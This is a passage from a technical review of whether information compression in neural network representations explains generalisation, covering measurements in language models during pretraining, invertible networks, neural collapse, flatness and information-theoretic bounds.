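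Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, showed that the choice of text can strongly affect the measured dimension. In Qwen3-8B, passages ending in nouns had a higher dimension than passages ending in prepositions, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, the passages ending in prepositions had the higher dimension.

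This happens because passages ending in the same word have similar representations. With 400 passages per word, the 128 nearest neighbours of a representation nearly all end in the same word, so the estimate reflects how the representation of one word varies with context. With ten passages per word, most of the neighbours end in other words, so the estimate reflects how the words are arranged. For a sample of N passages and a neighbourhood of k points, the switch between the two begins at N/k different words, or about 78 for 10,000 passages and k = 128. Adding words lowers the estimate below that number and raises it above. Osman and colleagues found the switch where the formula predicts it at all six neighbourhood sizes they tested.

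Schulte and Rügamer show that the true dimension of a language model's representations is zero, because there are only finitely many token sequences of a given length and a finite set of points has dimension zero however the points are arranged. In the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, they found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimated dimension. The estimate also followed an entropy that measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. They therefore suggest reading the estimate's profile across layers as a change in the spread of variance, not in dimension.

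### Measuring information during pretraining

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the information plane to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. They followed three OLMo2 models, with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, through their public checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they ran 10,000 samples of web text through the model and estimated how much information its representations carry about the preceding and following text.

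Whole passages rarely repeat, so they replaced the input X with the current token, or with the last two, three or four tokens. The target Y was an equally short stretch of the text that follows. The estimate for each layer has four steps:

1. Scale every representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions and convert the similarities into 100 shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for closer directions.
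3. Average the shares over all the text and calculate the entropy of the average.
4. Do the same for the occurrences of each token separately, and subtract the average of these entropies from the overall entropy.

Conklin and colleagues then divided the result by log 100 and averaged it over the layers. A temperature setting controls how sharply the shares favour close directions, so its role is similar to that of bin width.

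With two equally common tokens and only two reference directions, the estimate is 0.53 bits if the first token's representations have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second's have 0.1 and 0.9. If training turns the representations towards each other until the shares are 0.6 and 0.4 for the first token and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, the estimate drops to 0.03 bits. The two tokens still have different representations, so no information about them is lost.

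The estimate exactly equals the mutual information between the token and one of the 100 directions, picked at random with probabilities given by the shares. Later layers, however, receive the full vector rather than a single pick. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers almost always keep different prompts distinct, so the full vector identifies the current token throughout training, and the true information about that token stays constant.

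### Two phases, with exceptions

In the 7B and 32B models, the estimated information about the input and the target first rose together, then the estimate for the input fell slowly for most of pretraining. In the 7B model, this second phase began as the prediction error started to level off, as in the 2017 account. Information about the target held steady during the second phase when X and Y were single tokens, but it fell too when they were three or four tokens long. Conklin and colleagues suggest that preceding and following text are so alike that a model cannot easily compress one without the other.

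The 7B result was similar with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and with two other collections of text, so the phases probably do not come from one particular choice of directions or text. However, all these versions measure angles, so the phases could still depend on that choice of measure.

The smaller 1B model went through the first phase and then oscillated without compressing much. Conklin and colleagues infer that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. In the Pythia family, though, the 1.4B model compressed while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. They attribute this to Pythia's training set, which is about 7.5% of the size of OLMo2's and would leave the larger model undertrained. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and testing it would require training the same model on different amounts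 of data.

### Distance from the bottleneck bound

Conklin and colleagues measure how close a model is to optimal compression with the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call optimality. A value of 1 means that every bit of information the representation contains about the input is also information about the target. The ratio moved towards 1 in the 7B and 32B models during the second phase, and it was also close to 1 in finished models from several other families.

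Calculating the true bottleneck curve was feasible only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. The study therefore uses the straight line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) as the bound, with the caveat that the true curve may lie below it. If it does, a model could be optimal with a ratio below 1.

A second problem is that the line is a strict limit only when X is the whole input. If X is just the current token, the representation can also contain information from earlier tokens about the following text. For example, a representation that recorded only the previous token could help predict the next token while carrying almost no information about the current one, so its ratio would be far above 1.

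Sparse data also push the ratio towards 1. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each average in step 4 would cover just one representation, for both X and Y, so the two estimates would be identical and the ratio exactly 1, even for an untrained model. The ratio did rise with the number of tokens, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to the training objective. They warn that the four-token estimates are noisy but consider those for up to three tokens reliable. The single-token results are least exposed to this problem.

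### Links to benchmark scores

The study also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. With single tokens as X and Y, the rank correlations with average score were:

| Quantity | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the target | 0.08 |
| Ratio of target to input information | 0.52 |
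| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The last row, preference information, measures how well the representations separate answers that human raters preferred from those they rejected. It was the strongest predictor, although it reflects what a model has kept rather than how much it has compressed. It predicted instruction following (0.39), but the ratio did not (0.07).

The models behind these correlations also differ in training data, age and design, and models from the same family share many of these traits. Better training data could raise both the ratio and the scores without either affecting the other.

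### Which of these quantities are information

The measures differ in what they take from the network, and therefore in which changes they can detect.

| Measure | Calculated from | Effect of halving all representations | True value that it might stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (TwoNN, GRIDE) | Ratios of distances between neighbours | None | Cannot rise with depth; zero for token inputs |
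| Local rank | Responses to small input changes | None, unless the threshold is fixed | Number of directions in which T can move |
| Coding length | Probabilities of the next token | None, if the output layer compensates | Bits needed to encode the text with the model |
| Soft entropy (Conklin and colleagues) | Angles to random directions | None | I(X;T), which stays constant for the current token |

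Only coding length strictly measures information without further assumptions, and it measures the text rather than the representation. Intrinsic dimension and local rank are geometric measures. The soft-entropy estimate uses the formula for mutual information, but its value depends on angles and the chosen temperature, so its decrease during pretraining is best interpreted as geometric compression.

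The geometric measures can also disagree with one another. Turning all the representations towards a common direction lowers the soft-entropy estimate, but it can leave the ratios of neighbour distances, and therefore the estimated dimension, almost unchanged. In Pythia 6.9B, both the dimension and the soft-entropy estimate grew during training. In OLMo2 7B, the soft-entropy estimate fell. Measuring the dimension across layers at the same checkpoints would show whether OLMo2's representations also lost dimensions or only moved closer in angle.

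## Whether compression explains generalisation

Conklin and colleagues found that language models with a higher ratio of target to input information tended to score better on benchmarks. This correlation is weaker than most claims in the information-bottleneck account. Compression is necessary for generalisation if no network generalises well without it, sufficient if every network that compresses generalises well, and a cause if changing compression alone changes performance on new data. Compression can refer to the true I(X;T), an estimate of it, or the geometry of the representations, and each claim can hold for one of these and fail for another.

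Some studies measure generalisation as accuracy on new data, and others as the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the loss or error on new data and on training data. A network that guesses at random has a gap of about zero, so a small gap indicates good performance on new data only if the training error is also low.

### Networks that cannot lose information

If the input can be recovered exactly from a hidden layer, that layer has lost no information about the input. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a classifier in which every hidden layer has this property and trained it on ImageNet.

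Each block of i-RevNet takes its input as two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is a short stack of convolutions and ReLUs. Subtracting F(b) from the second output recovers a, so the block is invertible even if F is not. If F squares its input, for example, the pair (3, 5) becomes (5, 28), and 28 − 25 recovers the 3. Ordinary classifiers reduce the resolution of an image by discarding values, but i-RevNet moves those values into extra channels. It loses information only after the last hidden layer, when it averages over positions and computes scores for the 1,000 classes.

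A standard 50-layer ResNet with 26 million parameters misclassified 24.7% of the validation images. An i-RevNet with 181 million parameters had the same error rate, and one with 29 million had an error rate of 26.7%. At a similar size, the invertible network's error rate was about two percentage points higher, a gap that Jacobsen and colleagues expect more tuning to reduce.

i-RevNet generalises well even though its design prevents its hidden layers from losing any information about the input. This refutes the claim that hidden layers must lose true information for a network to generalise well. Ordinary deterministic networks had already cast doubt on the claim, because their I(X;T) almost never changes.

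The network did compress geometrically. With depth, its representations contracted and the classes became easier to separate. Its inverse was also very sensitive to small changes along many directions, so the forward network strongly shrank the corresponding input directions without removing them.

### Training a network not to cluster

Geometric compression might still be necessary for generalisation. Geiger concluded in the 2021 review that it is not, citing Goldfeld and colleagues, who had prevented clustering in a noisy tanh network without lowering test accuracy. However, that was a small network on the 12-digit task.

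Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested a larger network, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They subtracted a multiple of Galanti and colleagues' cluster-spread ratio from the training loss, so the network was rewarded for keeping each class spread out and the class means close together. The ratio dipped briefly, then rose for the rest of training, and the angles between the class means moved away from equal spacing. Accuracy on training and validation images was unaffected.

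Neural collapse is therefore not necessary for good generalisation. Because Han and colleagues changed the clustering directly, the experiment is also evidence that clustering does not cause good generalisation in this network. But the ratio also counts spread in directions that the output layer ignores, so a network can raise it without affecting the output. The experiment does not show that a network can generalise well without insensitivity in the directions that the output layer uses. In the stripe model, compressing the irrelevant coordinates by hand reproduced nearly all the benefit of feature learning, which is evidence that insensitivity does improve generalisation.

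Han and colleagues propose flatness as a better explanation. A trained network is flat if small changes to its weights barely raise the training loss. Ordinary measures of flatness depend on how a network's weights are scaled. If a layer's activations grow tenfold and the next weight w shrinks tenfold, the output stays the same, but the curvature of the loss with respect to w grows a hundredfold. Relative flatness, which is low for flat solutions, cancels this effect by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights.

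To test flatness, they rewarded networks for high values of this measure, which pushed the networks towards sharp solutions. With the reward, a ResNet10 on CIFAR-10 reached about 60% validation accuracy instead of 78%, and a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes reached 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered and the measure fell, from about 2,210 to 1.9 in the ResNet10.

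These results show that sharpness can accompany worse generalisation, but not that flatness is necessary, since 60% accuracy on ten classes is far above chance. The reward also conflicts with the classification loss, because it works only while the network's predictions are uncertain. The recovery relied partly on standard regularisation that Han and colleagues applied after removing the reward. They call flatness "potentially necessary" and note that encouraging more flatness does not substantially improve generalisation.

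They also proved that neural collapse leads to flatness. For k classes whose means lie at distance M from the overall mean, the measure is at most about

s² · k³ · M⁴ · exp(−s · M² · k/(k − 1)),

where s is the size of the output weights relative to the class means. With ten classes and M = 1, this is about 1.5 for s = 10 and 0.0001 for s = 20. Collapse is thus one route to a flat solution, which could explain why it often accompanies good generalisation without being required for it.

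### Compression in networks that overfit

Some networks compress and still perform poorly on new data, which is evidence that compression is not sufficient for generalisation. Geiger's review cites three networks studied by Saxe and colleagues. A tanh network that strongly overfitted its training data showed compression in the information plane. Two linear networks showed none, although one generalised well and the other overfitted. Similarly, in the 2017 experiment, networks trained on 5% of the patterns lost label information during the compression phase. These findings all rely on estimates of mutual information or, for the linear networks, on exact values under assumed noise.

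The timing of compression does not support a close link with generalisation either. Geiger cites work by Gabrié and colleagues in which compression and generalisation were not synchronised in wide networks. Schiemer and Ye saw a possible connection between the start of compression and the best time to stop training, but none between compression and generalisation.

A low true I(X;T) is not sufficient for generalisation, because a layer that memorises the training labels can carry only one bit and still fail on new inputs. Collapse of the training images is not sufficient either. Han and colleagues describe a network that maps every training image exactly to its class mean but maps new images to the means of the wrong classes. Geiger considers it plausible, though unproven, that clustering by class is sufficient for good classification, but Han and colleagues' example shows that new images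 must also join the right clusters.

Geiger concludes that a deterministic network can generalise well even if its representation is not a minimal sufficient statistic, and that having such a representation does not guarantee good generalisation. Six of the 20 studies in the review argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation. When a low Î(X;T) accompanies good performance, Geiger recommends looking for the reason in what the estimator measures.

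### A bound for learned representations

The memorising layer violates the original generalisation bound, which assumes a fixed representation. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues corrected this in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*

They first improved the bound for a fixed representation, such as one learned from a separate data set. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the generalisation gap is at most

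√( (I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n ),

where n is the number of training examples and I(X;T|Y) is the redundant information, which T carries about the input beyond the label. The original bound grew with 2^I(X;T), so with 10,000 examples it became uninformative above about 14 bits. With the same number of examples and 100 bits of redundant information, the new expression is about 0.1.

For a representation learned from the training set, they added a second term:

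√( (I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n ).

Here φ is the encoder, the function that computes T, and S is the training set. I(φ;S) measures how much information the trained encoder contains about its training examples. It is zero if training produces the same encoder whatever the examples. The memorising layer has almost no redundant information, but its encoder stores at least about one bit per training example. The second term therefore grows in proportion to n, and the bound does not shrink as the training set grows.

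The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest sum of the two terms gives the best guarantee. In the networks that Kawaguchi and colleagues measured, the estimated first term fell with depth and the estimated second term rose.

The theorem concerns true information and assumes a finite number of possible inputs and encoders. An extension to binned estimates replaces I(X;T|Y) with its binned value and adds twice the largest change in the loss from passing the binned activations to the later layers. Wider bins lower the information but increase this extra term, so widening the bins does not necessarily tighten the bound. The extension provides the connection between binned information and generalisation that Goldfeld and Polyanskiy had found missing in 2020.

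The bound guarantees a small generalisation gap if the redundant information, I(X;T|Y), is low and the encoder depends little on the training set. It does not show that low redundant information is necessary, and Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling it is only one way to control the gap. The bound also does not show that ordinary training improves generalisation by reducing I(X;T|Y). In a deterministic network that keeps all inputs distinct, this quantity is constant unless the activations are rounded.

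To see how well the two terms predict the actual gap, they trained 540 ResNets on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the architecture, weight decay, batch size, data and random seed. The table gives the correlations with the gap in loss.

| Estimated quantity | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T\|Y), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;T\|Y), lowest layer value | 0.70 | 0.71 |
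| Information the whole network keeps about the training set | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Sum of both terms, average over layers | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Sum of both terms, lowest layer value | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The sum in the theorem did best, but its advantage over the average redundant information was tiny in rank correlation and disappeared with a simpler estimate of the second term. In a smaller experiment with 216 networks, which held one estimate of I(X;T) fixed, the linear correlation was 0.38 for redundant information alone and 0.41 for the sum.

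These results are correlations between estimated information and the generalisation gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated I(X;T|Y) for the ResNets by assuming noise that the networks did not contain, so the values reflect distances between representations. Weight decay and batch size could affect both these distances and the gap. The direction of the correlation also varies. Among the bottleneck networks in the 2026 study by Adilova and colleagues, those with more information tended to be more accurate.

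Other theoretical work also links information loss to smaller generalisation gaps. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (He et al., 2023) uses a noisy approximation of the network to derive a bound that tightens with depth. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) includes the information lost in irreversible layers in a bound. Both are upper bounds, so they cannot show that a network must lose information to generalise. *Recognizable Information Bottleneck* (2023) also describes the guarantees of existing bottleneck methods as vacuous in real applications, meaning that they are too loose to rule out poor performance.

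### Tighter classes and delayed generalisation

Sakamoto and Sato bound the test error directly through geometry. For two classes with the same values of m and V, their result is

test error ≤ 1 / (1 + m²/V).

V is the within-class variance over all possible inputs, and m is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary, if the mean is on the correct side. Both are calculated after dividing the representations by the length of the longest one. For m = 0.3, the bound is 50% when V = 0.09, 10% when V = 0.01 and about 1% when V = 0.001. With more than two classes, the bound sums one such term for each wrong class.

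The proof uses the fact that a quantity with a small variance is rarely far from its mean. Tight clusters are therefore sufficient for low test error if they include new inputs and their means are on the correct side of the boundaries. This condition is demanding because it already includes much of what good generalisation means. A small V for the training images alone does not meet it, although Sakamoto and Sato's earlier result on sample size limits the difference between the variance for training images and the variance for new ones.

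They examined the bound during grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise much later. In their MNIST network with enlarged initial weights, the training images of two digits were already well separated in the early phase. On average, the new images had shifted towards the correct side of the boundary, but they were so spread out that many lay on the wrong side. With further training, the training images collapsed to nearly single points, the spread of the new images shrank, and test accuracy rose to 88% by step 100,000.

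At every strength of weight decay tested, the within-class variance of the training images fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted the training data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Weight decay could have produced each change separately, so this correlation over time does not establish that the tighter clusters caused the improvement in accuracy.

Han and colleagues observed a different order in a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Its clusters began to tighten while it was still memorising, before it generalised, so the start of clustering does not reliably mark the start of generalisation. Relative flatness, however, changed sharply near the start of generalisation. The two studies used different tasks, networks and measures of clustering,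 so either order may be possible.

### Compressing the weights

Compression can also refer to the network's weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. A network whose weights have a short description need not have clustered representations or a low I(X;T).

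Writing down millions of weights efficiently is difficult, so they used an indirect method called prequential coding. A sender and a receiver both have the training images, the untrained network and the training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. For each block, both use the current network's predictions to define the code, so labels that the network predicts well take few bits. Both then train the network on all the labels sent so far before moving to the next block. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the trained network without having been sent any weights.

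The regret is the total length of this message minus the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. Suppose that 10,000 images have random labels from ten classes. No network can predict them in advance, so the message takes at least about 33,000 bits on average. If the final network has memorised the labels, it encodes them in almost no bits, so the regret is also about 33,000 bits. Labels with a learnable pattern need far fewer bits after the first few blocks, so the regret is much lower.

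Yang and colleagues proved that the average regret is at least as large as a description length of the trained weights. When training involves no randomness, this length is the uncertainty about the final weights for someone who knows the training inputs and the procedure but not the labels. The theorem requires that the final network fit its training labels closely and that the weights not reveal those labels too precisely. Nobody can check the second requirement directly for a realistic network.

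This description length can be very small. It is zero if every image has only one possible label, because the inputs then determine the labels and therefore the final weights. In that case, the regret measures how many examples the network needs before it predicts well, rather than how complex the trained weights are.

They also derived a bound on test error from the regret, for a fixed collection of examples split at random into training and test sets. The bound has to allow for every possible split, which makes it too loose to be informative. For a network with no training errors, it never rules out that every test prediction is wrong, however small the regret.

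This approach is also connected to the bottleneck, because the information an encoder contains about its training set cannot exceed the average length of a code for its weights. A short code for the weights therefore limits the second term in the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, but not the first term, which concerns the representation.

The paper's strongest evidence is empirical. Across 540 CIFAR-10 networks, the regret had a linear correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether the gap was measured in loss or in error. The best measure from Kawaguchi and colleagues, which the comparison omits, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.76. The regret also correlated strongly with the gap in 99 CIFAR-100 networks, except for three that barely fitted their training data and had negative regret.

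We should expect the regret to correlate strongly with the generalisation gap because of how it is calculated. The network predicts each block of labels before training on it, so the message length is a sum of losses on unseen examples. Subtracting the final loss on the training examples gives the regret, which is much like the gap averaged over growing training sets. The regret is useful because it can be computed without a separate test set, but the correlation does not show that compressing the weights causes generalisation.

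### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an ideal decoder, whereas the later layers of a network can extract only some of what a representation contains. Cheong (2025), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Information Theory and Geometry*, a master's thesis, explains and tests a version of the bottleneck that takes this limit into account. It builds on a definition of usable information by Xu and colleagues (2019):

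usable information about Y = H(Y) − lowest average log loss of any permitted decoder.

In the XOR network, if only linear decoders are permitted, the usable information about the label is 0 bits at the input and 1 bit at the hidden layer. Usable information can therefore increase with processing, unlike mutual information. For a layer of a neural network, a natural set of permitted decoders is all the functions that the later layers could compute for some setting of their weights.

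Dubois and colleagues (2020) used this definition to replace both terms of the bottleneck objective. A representation should maximise usable information about the label and minimise usable information about other differences between inputs of the same class. They measure the second quantity by how well a permitted decoder could learn arbitrary relabellings of the inputs within a class. For example, if the decoder can learn to call some cats "dog" and others "cat", the representation contains usable information beyond the correct label. It contains none if all cats have the same representation, because the decoder then cannot tell them apart.

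They proved that when a representation achieves both aims, every permitted decoder with the lowest possible training error also has the lowest possible test error. This is because the decoder cannot treat the training cats differently from new ones. The theorem assumes that each input has one correct label and that the permitted decoders meet some conditions.

This is a sufficiency result, and it avoids the problem that I(X;T) is infinite or constant in deterministic networks. But the two aims concern all possible inputs, and achieving them on a finite training set does not guarantee achieving them on new data. The theorem also does not establish whether ordinary training produces such a representation.

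Cheong tested this with two networks on two data sets, measuring usable information and the clustering ratio of Papyan and colleagues at every layer. Deeper layers were more compressed, but the information planes based on usable information showed no compression phase during training. Geometric compression correlated with generalisation in only one of the four combinations of network and data set. Cheong concluded that neither kind of compression is necessary for generalisation.
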